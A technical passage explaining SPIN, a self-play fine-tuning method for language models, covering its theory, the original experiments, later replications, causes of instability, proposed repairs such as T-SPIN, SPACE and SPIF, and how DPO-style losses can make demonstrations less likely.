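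A smaller difference is that DPO uses the logistic loss, while SPIN's theory also covers other convex, decreasing losses, such as the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - z)$.

### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove two main results. The first, their Theorem 5.2, assumes that $\ell$ is convex and decreasing with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly. It has two parts:

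- If $\pi_t = \pi_E$, the current parameters are a global minimum of the loss for every $\beta \ge 0$.
- If $\pi_t \ne \pi_E$, there is some $\beta$ for which the current parameters are not a global minimum.

The first part follows from symmetry. When demonstrations and samples come from the same distribution, swapping them doesn't change the distribution of pairs, so a gap of $\Delta$ is as likely as a gap of $-\Delta$. By convexity, $\tfrac12[\ell(\Delta) + \ell(-\Delta)] \ge \ell(0)$. An unchanged model has a loss of $\ell(0)$, so no update can lower the average loss.

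For the second part, consider the loss of a model that matches the demonstrator, as a function of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ this is $\ell(0)$, the same as for the unchanged model. Its slope there is

$$\ell'(0)\,\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_t) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_E)\big]$$

which is negative if the two policies differ. For a small enough $\beta$, matching the demonstrator therefore gives a lower loss than staying put. This does not guarantee that the $\beta$ a developer has picked is small enough.

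Theorem 5.4 gives the size of each step. It assumes the logistic loss, training that reaches the global minimum, and a model able to represent the result. The next policy is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

To see why, take any two responses $a$ and $b$ to a prompt. The pair with $a$ as the demonstration and $b$ as the sample turns up with probability $\pi_E(a)\,\pi_t(b)$, and the reverse pair with probability $\pi_E(b)\,\pi_t(a)$. The logistic loss over both is lowest when the gap in score equals the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities:

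$$f(a) - f(b) = \log \frac{\pi_E(a)\,\pi_t(b)}{\pi_E(b)\,\pi_t(a)}$$

So the best score is $\log(\pi_E/\pi_t)$, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. By construction, the score is also $\beta \log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$. Setting the two equal and solving for $\pi_{t+1}$ gives the formula. Under these assumptions, the update changes the model for any positive $\beta$ unless $\pi_t$ already equals $\pi_E$.

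In both theorems, the target is the distribution of the demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the model can achieve.

### A worked update

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The demonstrator writes them with probabilities $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and the starting model with probabilities $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$, so the ratios $\pi_E/\pi_0$ are 2, 1 and 0.25. The update raises each ratio to the power $1/\beta$, multiplies it by the model's current probability for that response, and rescales the results to sum to one.

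| $\beta$ | Before rescaling | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.424, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.46, 0.32, 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.200, 0.300, 0.025 | 0.79, 0.20, 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 307.2, 0.300, 0.0000004 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 |

With $\beta = 1$, the model matches the demonstrator's distribution after one iteration. With $\beta = 2$, it moves part of the way, and a second iteration takes it to about $(0.53, 0.32, 0.15)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, it overshoots. The first response becomes more common than in the demonstrations, and the second loses a third of its probability even though that probability was already correct. A second iteration at $\beta = 0.5$ returns the model to exactly $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$. Chen and colleagues conclude from the formula that SPIN naturally converges to the demonstrator, but in this example it does so only if $\beta$ is large enough.

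Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in every iteration but the last. At that value, the formula predicts that the model will give one response almost all the time. This did not happen, presumably because training stopped far short of the minimum. Each iteration made two passes over the data with a peak learning rate of at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$. In real runs, the formula is a better guide to the direction of an update than to its size. They raised $\beta$ to 5 in the last iteration, which fits their remark that larger values make training more stable as the model nears its target.

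### The original experiment

Chen and colleagues released SPIN in January 2024. They started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B (an open model with 7 billion parameters) that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues, keeping only the first exchange of each, and ran four iterations. By their timings, this took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, including about six hours to generate samples.

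They scored the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests that was then a standard benchmark for open models. The tests cover school science (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), ambiguous pronouns (Winogrande), mathematical word problems (GSM8K), plausible continuations of a text (HellaSwag), and academic and professional knowledge (MMLU).

| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
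|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.76 | 44.39 | 75.77 | 25.85 | 81.69 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, first iteration | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, second | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, third | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
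| SPIN, fourth | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 | 61.31 |

The average rose by 2.66 points in the first iteration, 1.32 in the second, 0.85 in the third and 0.19 in the fourth. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to open-ended questions out of ten, the model's score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 by the third iteration.

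More than three quarters of the leaderboard gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while Winogrande and MMLU fell slightly. *SPACE* (2025), a paper on a rival method, reports GSM8K scores of 37.68 for the original Mistral-7B and 25.85 for the fine-tuned Zephyr model. Fine-tuning seems to have lowered the score by about 12 points, and four iterations of SPIN brought it back to roughly its original level. The GSM8K gain is therefore useful, but it is weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics from the demonstrations.

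The comparison with DPO drew much of the attention. Hugging Face had trained the same starting model with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had rated. SPIN nearly matched the DPO model's leaderboard average after one iteration and passed it after two, without any preference data. Chen and colleagues also describe their results as comparable on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, but Shen and colleagues quote a published score of 7.34 for the DPO model, well above SPIN's 6.78. MT-Bench is closer to what most people use a chat model for, since five of the six leaderboard tests are multiple choice.

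Preference data also helped after SPIN. When Chen and colleagues trained their final model with DPO on the same 62,000 pairs, the average rose from 63.16 to 64.05 and TruthfulQA from 54.90 to 60.07.

### More data, more epochs or more iterations

Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out where the gains came from. They ran one epoch of SPIN on 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 demonstrations, and the leaderboard average rose with each increase. For comparison, they trained Mistral-7B with SFT on all 200,000 dialogues for three epochs, and the second and third epochs added less than one point. This supports their claim that SPIN produced improvements from the data that further SFT did not.

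The second experiment tested whether more training on the first batch of samples would work as well as further iterations. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and none of the later epochs reached the level of the second iteration. But the second iteration used fresh samples, twice as many pairs, and a newer reference policy for measuring implicit reward, and the experiment didn't separate their effects. In a similar test in *SPACE*, fresh samples also beat extra epochs on old ones. Each iteration had the same number of pairs, so the gain there didn't come from having more of them. However, that test used a different loss and also updated the reference policy.

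### The demonstrations came from an OpenAI model

Chen and colleagues describe the game as distinguishing human responses from a model's. But they selected their 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a set of about 1.4 million written by language models, so models wrote both responses in every pair they constructed.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The demonstration, which the paper labels "ground truth", opens with "I don't have access to current data", a stock phrase of chat assistants that no human expert would need. Before self-play, the model answered with precise percentages that seem to be made up. Afterward, its answer opened with almost the same disclaimer as the demonstration and gave no percentages.

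Imitation improved the answer in that case. In another example, about economic growth in the town of Horsham, the model after three iterations copied the teacher's opening disclaimer but not its caution about figures. It then forecast growth of 2.3% a year, which it credited to a 2019 report by the consultancy PwC.

The experiment is therefore a case of distillation, with a 7-billion-parameter student and a much stronger teacher. The label "demonstration wins" is more plausible here than it might be for human writing, because the teacher was better at most of these tasks. The results also depend on a stronger model's demonstrations, although Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a way to strengthen a model without help from a stronger one. The experiment did not test SPIN on demonstrations written by people.

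### Attempts to repeat the result

Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the closest thing to an independent replication. They started from the original Mistral-7B, skipped SFT, and ran one iteration of SPIN for one epoch on 50,000 of the UltraChat dialogues. The model scored 7.04 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.77 for their own SFT model, which was trained for three epochs on UltraChat, and a published score of 6.64 for Zephyr's SFT model.

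This is good evidence that SPIN can beat SFT on conversation. The lead of 0.27 is larger than the 0.11 that Shen and colleagues dismiss as noise elsewhere in the paper, though it comes from one run. The published 6.64 also raises a doubt about the original result, because Chen and colleagues measured 5.94 for their starting model. If the true baseline was nearer 6.64, most of their 0.84 gain disappears. The gap between the two baseline scores could also come from different checkpoints or prompt formats.

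Two later papers re-ran SPIN as a baseline for their own methods, each on ten tests and for five iterations:

| Run | Start | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr, six tests | 58.14 | 63.16 | 63.16 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Zephyr, ten tests | 38.56 | 41.14 | 40.62 |
| *SPACE*, Zephyr, ten tests | 44.88 | 48.25 | 47.26 |
| *SPACE*, original Mistral-7B, ten tests | 48.42 | 49.33 | 48.57 |

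In both papers, SPIN improved the Zephyr model by less than in the original paper, and scores slipped after the third iteration. The two papers should probably count as one replication, because their third-iteration SPIN scores on Zephyr are identical on all eight tests they share, which suggests a common run. Each paper also proposes a fix for SPIN's instability, which gave the researchers a reason to want SPIN to look unstable.

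The gain on the original Mistral-7B was much smaller and had almost disappeared by the last iteration. Zephyr may have gained more because its starting score was artificially low. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and length, Zephyr scored 2.76 and the untuned Mistral-7B scored 23.63. Fine-tuning on dialogues should not destroy a model's ability to follow instructions, so the evaluation probably understated Zephyr's ability, perhaps because of the prompt format. If so, almost any further training on similar prompts might have raised its scores.

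The SFT results in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* fit that explanation. Two more epochs of SFT on 50,000 dialogues raised Zephyr's average from 38.56 to 40.65, about the same as SPIN's final average on the same amount of data. SFT on all 200,000 dialogues reached 42.01, above SPIN's best. Chen and colleagues, in contrast, found that another epoch of SFT made the model worse, and neither paper explains the difference. The results agree better with those of Li and colleagues, who found nearly identical averages for SFT and SPIN on three other models.

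There are practical obstacles to settling this by repeating the original experiment. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) report in their code repository that the datasets they first uploaded were wrong, and that they replaced them in April 2024. They also note that the project behind the starting model has since changed its SFT checkpoint. Scores for the released models vary too. For the second-iteration model, the model page of UCLA-AGI, the account that hosts the models, lists public leaderboard scores of 30.86 on GSM8K and 76.64 on Winogrande, while the paper reports 35.78 and 72.30. These differences of four to five points between evaluations of what should be the same model are larger than most of the gains from one iteration to the next.

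### Later uses

Most work on SPIN in 2025 and 2026 has been on improving it. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026), for example, trains each new model against samples from up to three earlier ones. Some different methods also use the name. verl's *Recipe* for self-play fine-tuning, part of an open-source training library, has a model answer each mathematics problem several times and uses a rule to choose the better answer. Both responses in each pair are model samples, with no demonstrations.

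The same group adapted SPIN to image generators in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps. Computing the probability of a finished image would require summing over every path of steps that could lead to it, so their loss compares whole paths instead. The model beat SFT after one iteration and a DPO-trained version after two. After three, its images scored higher than the starting model's 79.8% of the time on an automatic measure of human preference. The demonstrations were images that people had already picked over an alternative, so the dataset depended on human comparisons even though the training did not use the losing images.

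## Why does repeated self-play stall or become unstable?

Any successful imitation method should level off. SPIN trains a model to imitate a fixed set of demonstrations, so the model has nothing left to learn once its samples match them. Li and colleagues ran their own variant of self-play on Qwen3-4B for six iterations, and the average score flattened after the third. They attributed this to the limit of imitation.

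*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* described SPIN as unstable within months of its release, and in later reruns its performance peaked and then declined. This decline needs another explanation. The updates could be too large, the training signal could fade as the samples improve, or the reward could fail to track what the model generates.

### Updates that overshoot

SPIN's exact update multiplies $\pi_t$ by $(\pi_E/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $e_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_E(y \mid x)$ be the model's error on a response, measured in log-probability. Taking logarithms of the update and subtracting $\log \pi_E$ gives

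$$e_{t+1}(y) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) e_t(y) - \log Z_t(x)$$

where $Z_t(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses $a$ and $b$:

$$e_{t+1}(a) - e_{t+1}(b) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)\big[e_t(a) - e_t(b)\big]$$

Each iteration multiplies the relative error by $1 - 1/\beta$. Repeated exact updates therefore converge only if that factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $\beta > 1/2$. (This $\beta$ is the $\lambda$ of Chen and colleagues.)

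| $\beta$ | Factor | Effect of repeated exact updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | Each iteration removes a fifth of the error |
| 1 | 0 | The first iteration removes all of it |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | The model overshoots, by less each time |
| 0.5 | −1 | The model swings between two policies forever |
| 0.1 | −9 | Each overshoot is nine times the last |

Li and colleagues prove a related result for $\beta \ge 1$, that the KL divergence from demonstrator to model shrinks at least as fast as the factor. Their lemma doesn't cover $\beta = 0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used in three of their four iterations. In the earlier three-response example, the starting model's probability ratio of the third response to the first was eight times too high. One exact update at $\beta = 0.1$ would make that ratio $8^9$ (about 134 million) times too low.

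Real training avoids this by stopping early. If it covers only a fraction $s$ of the distance, in log-probability, to the exact minimum, the factor becomes $1 - s/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model matches the demonstrator at $s = 0.1$, and errors shrink as long as $s$ is below 0.2. In Chen and colleagues' first iteration, training took only about 1,560 small steps.

Nothing guarantees that such a schedule stops in the right place. The formula assumes unlimited demonstrations and samples for every prompt, while SPIN has one demonstration and usually one or two samples for each. With so few pairs, a flexible model can always lower the loss by widening the gaps further. Li and colleagues found that the size of SPIN's gradient fell from around $10^4$ to around $10^{-4}$ during training, which is consistent with the model having separated nearly all its training pairs. How far the policy moves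 therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how soon the loss flattens.

The schedule also makes the shrinking gains in the original experiment harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model was approaching its limit, but they also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two iterations, and the larger $\beta$ in the last one made pairs lose weight much sooner. A pair's weight falls to about 12% after its log-probability gap widens by 20 with $\beta = 0.1$, but after it widens by only 0.4 with $\beta = 5$. The final iteration gained 0.19 points, but its settings allowed the model to change very little.

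### When the samples match the demonstrations

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* and *SPACE* both attribute the instability to the model's samples becoming more like the demonstrations as the model improves. If a sample $y'$ is identical to the demonstration $y$, the two implicit rewards cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ for every policy. Both papers infer that every policy is then optimal, so the policy can drift arbitrarily during training.

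When a human demonstration and the model's sample are identical, the pair has zero gradient and doesn't affect training. But even a model whose distribution matches the demonstrator's will usually produce a different response, because the two responses are sampled independently.

Suppose a demonstrator and a model each write one of the same two emails with equal probability. A quarter of the pairs put the first email above the second, a quarter do the reverse, and half contain the same email twice. If the model doesn't change, the loss is 0.693. If it changes to an 88–12 split, then with $\beta = 1$ the gap is 2 for one ordering of the two emails and −2 for the other, and the average loss rises to 0.910. The loss is lowest when the model doesn't change, by the symmetry behind the first part of Chen and colleagues' Theorem 5.2. With the logistic loss, this minimum is unique because that loss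 is strictly convex.

The vanishing-gap argument still holds in a weaker form. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same move to an 88–12 split raises the loss only from 0.693 to 0.696, so the loss penalises the move very weakly. The symmetry also holds only on average. For any one prompt, the data rank a particular demonstration above a particular sample, with no reverse pair to balance it. Once the two sources are indistinguishable, the labels are random, and a large model can memorise them. Li and colleagues similarly worry that the implicit reward will overfit pairs in which the demonstration is no better than the sample.

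The published runs probably did not get this far. SPIN's scores on Zephyr peaked at the third iteration and were still below those of a model trained with SFT on more of the same data.

### A high reward with a low probability

SPIN's reward measures how much more probable a response has become since the previous iteration, whereas generation depends on how probable it is now. Suppose training raises the probability of a demonstration from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of the previous model's sample from 0.20 to 0.10. The demonstration now has the higher implicit reward because its probability tripled while the sample's halved, but the model is still more than three times as likely to write the sample.

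Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, show how this weakens DPO's training signal. If $m$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the DPO gap is $\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})$, where $\theta$ denotes the current policy and $\text{ref}$ the reference policy. When $\beta = 1$, $m_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $m_\theta$ has reached $-1$, the gap is 2 and the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. The policy still prefers the rejected response, but the pair now has little effect on training. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction". In a standard comparison dataset, they found that even a reference model with prior preference training favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

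Self-play makes it more likely that a demonstration will have a higher reward than a model sample but a lower log-probability, because the sample comes from the reference policy, which tends to assign it a high probability. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* measured both reward and log-probability on Zephyr. On average, demonstrations had higher log-probabilities than samples in SPIN's first iteration but lower ones in the second and third, although their rewards were higher. In the second iteration, demonstrations had a higher reward but a lower log-probability in nearly half of the examples.

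That last figure is weaker evidence of a fault than the reversal in the averages. Even if a model matched the demonstrator perfectly, an independent sample would be more probable than the demonstration about half the time. Length also affects the comparison, because longer responses have lower probabilities whatever their quality. A perfect match would make the averages equal, so their reversal suggests that the model is concentrating on text other than the demonstrations.

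### Adding samples from the initial model

*Triplets Better Than Pairs*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, proposes T-SPIN to fix both the vanishing gap and the mismatch. Each prompt comes with three responses: the demonstration $y$, a sample $y'$ from the previous iteration's model, and a sample $y_0$ from the model before any self-play. The loss ranks them in that order:

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) + \eta\, \ell\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

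Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss, $\alpha = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$ (the paper writes $\beta$ for $\eta$). In the first iteration $\eta$ is zero, because $y'$ and $y_0$ then come from the same model. The second term is meant to provide a signal after the first term's signal has faded. It also adds another label based on origin, by treating the latest model's responses as better than the initial model's.

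T-SPIN has no reference policy because its derivation replaces SPIN's penalty for moving away from the previous model with an entropy bonus. The reward becomes $\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so a higher reward now always means a higher probability. Training also needs no second model in memory, and the developer generates the initial samples only once.

The drawback is that a model that already matches the demonstrator no longer stays there. Suppose the demonstrator and the previous model both write three responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. By the same symmetry as before, the first term of the loss is lowest when every gap is zero. In SPIN, a zero gap means the model hasn't changed, but in T-SPIN it means all three responses have the same probability, one third. A model that gave every possible string of text the same probability would write gibberish. The second term, with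 a tenth of the weight, pushes the model in a different direction, and the combined loss would be lowest at the demonstrator's distribution only by coincidence. T-SPIN therefore depends on brief training at least as much as SPIN does.

In practice it worked better. The table gives Zephyr's ten-test average after each iteration on 50,000 demonstrations, from a start of 38.56.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
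|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN without initial-model samples | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

In its second iteration, T-SPIN passed the 42.01 that SFT reached with four times as many demonstrations. The version without initial-model samples finished 1.17 points above SPIN, and adding those samples raised the score by another 1.68. A version that kept the samples but restored the reference policy scored below T-SPIN in every iteration, so adding the samples and removing the reference policy both seem to matter.

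Much of the improvement comes from IFEval, the instruction-following test on which Zephyr's starting score was suspiciously low. Over the other nine tests, the starting model averages 42.5, SPIN finishes at 42.6, SFT on the larger dataset scores 44.5 and T-SPIN finishes at 44.8. Without IFEval, T-SPIN still beats SPIN but loses nearly all of its lead over SFT, and SPIN barely improves on the starting model. On the original Mistral-7B, whose starting IFEval score was more plausible, T-SPIN raised the ten-test average from 42.51 to 45.02, while SPIN lowered it to 42.32.

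SPIN's declines may be partly noise. The same research group ran SPIN on Mistral-7B for both papers, but the second-iteration GSM8K score was 39.67 in one and 32.85 in the other. A gap that size on one test moves a ten-test average by 0.7 points, more than SPIN's entire drop on Zephyr from 41.14 to 40.62. T-SPIN's steady rise on two models is harder to explain by chance. But both are 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and their low starting scores on some tests left more room than usual for improvement.

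### Other repairs

*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* tests two ways to regularize SPIN. The first adds a KL penalty towards the initial model, so the reference policy becomes a blend of the initial and previous models. (DITTO goes further by keeping its reference policy fixed.) The second draws rejected samples from all earlier iterations, which game theorists call fictitious play. If successive models overshoot in opposite directions, their average is a steadier opponent. On Gemma-2B, the penalty helped on some tasks, and fictitious play looked promising from the third iteration.

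*SPACE* trains the model to classify each response separately as a demonstration or a sample. With equal numbers of each, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right) + \log \sigma\left(-\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Because the *SPACE* loss scores each response on its own, the terms for a demonstration and an identical model sample no longer cancel. Together they hold the response's probability at its current value. The paper proves that the exact minimum of the loss is the demonstrator's distribution and that a model already matching that distribution stays there. It presents the second property as an advantage over SPIN, but SPIN has it too. SPIN also has the first property with $\beta = 1$, the scale built into the *SPACE* loss. A comparison with SPIN at that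 setting would show how much of the improvement comes from the new loss and how much from a safer step size.

On Mistral-7B, *SPACE*'s score rose in every iteration, from 50.18 to 52.43 on a slightly different set of ten tests, while SPIN's moved between 47.82 and 49.33. In the same experiment, a self-play version of SimPO, a preference loss without a reference policy, fell on GSM8K from 41.51 in the second iteration to 34.38 in the fifth, so removing the reference policy doesn't guarantee stability.

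Yuan and colleagues' HyPO ignores the reference policy only when that policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. It does this by replacing $m_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, m_{\text{ref}})$ in the DPO gap. On collected comparisons, this raised the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more probable from 55.9% to 60.4%. They didn't test HyPO on self-play, where it would break the symmetry that keeps a model in place once it matches the human demonstrations.

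Li and colleagues address the unbounded gaps directly. Their method, SPIF, uses a squared loss that pulls the implicit reward of demonstrations towards 0.5 and that of samples towards −0.5, so that widening a gap beyond those targets costs the model something. They compared it with SPIN and *SPACE* over three iterations, with five random seeds and two newer models alongside a Mistral-7B. These are the averages on four multiple-choice tests after the third iteration:

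| Model | SPIN | *SPACE* | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIF scored highest on all three models, but only by small margins. *SPACE* did much worse here than in its own paper. On GSM8K with Mistral-7B, its lead over SPIN after three iterations was 0.4 points, compared with 5.3 in the original, although Li and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version of the model. SPIN did not collapse. Its average rose throughout on the two smaller models and dipped by 0.1 in the last iteration on the largest. But Li and colleagues stopped SPIN at the third iteration, where it had peaked on Zephyr, so their runs don't show whether newer models would decline later.

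## Why can the demonstration become less likely, and does a supervised loss prevent it?

A DPO-style loss can keep falling while the demonstrations become less probable. The loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, and that gap widens whenever the rejected response loses more log-probability than the chosen one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for this drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses as the loss falls. The lost probability goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

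Ordinary preference data has the same problem. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses in held-out comparisons was lower after DPO than before. This displacement is more of a problem when the pairs are constructed from demonstrations and model samples, because the developer usually wants the model to write more like the demonstrations.

### A falling loss

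Take a demonstration and a model sample of 50 tokens each, both with a log-probability of −50 under the reference policy. Suppose that after some training the demonstration is at −55 and the sample at −75. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap in implicit reward is

$$\Delta_\theta = 0.1\,\big[(-55 + 50) - (-75 + 50)\big] = 0.1\,(-5 + 25) = 2$$

and the DPO loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127. By that measure training is going well, yet the demonstration is now about 150 times less probable than it was.

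The DPO loss doesn't stop the demonstration's probability from falling further. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a model with a free parameter for every response. They prove that the loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the chosen ones keep any positive probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to text that isn't in the data. A larger $\beta$ can slow this shift but doesn't change its endpoint.

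Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only preference pair ranks $a$ above $b$. A policy that never writes $b$ minimises the DPO loss even if it writes $c$, the worst response, half the time. Adding $-\log \pi_\theta(a)$ to the loss leaves only one minimiser, the policy that always writes $a$.

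Chen and colleagues' theorems about SPIN avoid this problem by assuming the full distributions of demonstrations and samples, so the same response can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another. A real training run is much closer to the case Fisch and colleagues describe.

### How lowering one response can lower another

In the earlier example with three emails, each response had its own score. Raising the score of the chosen email and lowering that of the rejected one could only make the chosen email more probable. A neural network computes every probability from the same parameters, so a change meant for one response affects others. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. A small DPO step of size $\epsilon$ on one pair changes the chosen response's log-probability by about

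$$\epsilon\,\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w^\top g_l\big)$$

This is negative if $g_w^\top g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, which can happen when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger.

When pairs are constructed by preferring demonstrations over model samples, the demonstration shouldn't become less likely on average at the very start of training, because the expected step is then a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) step. The risk comes later, when the developer keeps lowering the probability of a stored batch of samples.

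Razin and colleagues traced the effect to the way a language model represents text. The model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding. It scores each possible next token by the dot product of the hidden embedding with that token's own vector, called its unembedding. If the chosen and rejected responses are each a single token, with unembeddings $W_w$ and $W_l$, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$.

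Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", with the invented unembeddings No $= (-2, 1)$, Never $= (-3, -1)$ and Yes $= (2, 1)$. The first number represents agreement. The direction of the update is $(1, 2)$, because subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels most of the disagreement they share. If the unembeddings stay fixed, moving the hidden embedding by $(1, 2)$ adds 0 to the score of "No", −5 to that of "Never" and 4 to that of "Yes". If the probabilities were 80%, 10% and 10%, they become 13%, 0.01% and 87%. "No" is now much more likely relative to "Never", but the model's most likely answer has changed from "No" to "Yes".

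Something similar happened in real models. Razin and colleagues used prompts that state an opinion and ask whether the model agrees. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Among the tokens that gained |
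|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The displacement in the last row is benign because the probability went to variants of the same word. The other rows show that displacement can be catastrophic even with one prompt and one-token answers, so catastrophic displacement does not require long responses or conflicts between training examples.

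For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a warning sign that a developer can compute before training, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of each response, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w^\top H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients. Razin and colleagues sorted a standard comparison dataset by the score, took five groups of 512 pairs and trained on each group separately. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance, which earlier work had suggested as a cause, did not predict whether the chosen responses would lose probability.

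In pairs with a high score, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. A terse human email paired with a long model draft fits this pattern, which is a reason for caution with constructed pairs. But the datasets in these tests contained rated comparisons, so applying the finding to constructed pairs is a guess.

The most worrying result is that DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often even when the training is meant only to teach refusal. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and labelled refusals as preferred, using a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding a supervised term prevented the drop. Training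 only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign in that setting.

### The weight of the supervised term

The obvious remedy is to add the demonstration's own log-probability to the loss. Many papers call this a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives a version that divides by the number of tokens:

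$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

The supervised term penalizes making the demonstration less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the 50-token example with $\lambda = 1$, the supervised term rises from 1 to 1.1 as the demonstration's log-probability falls from −50 to −55. The total loss still drops from 1.693 to 1.227, because the preference loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127.

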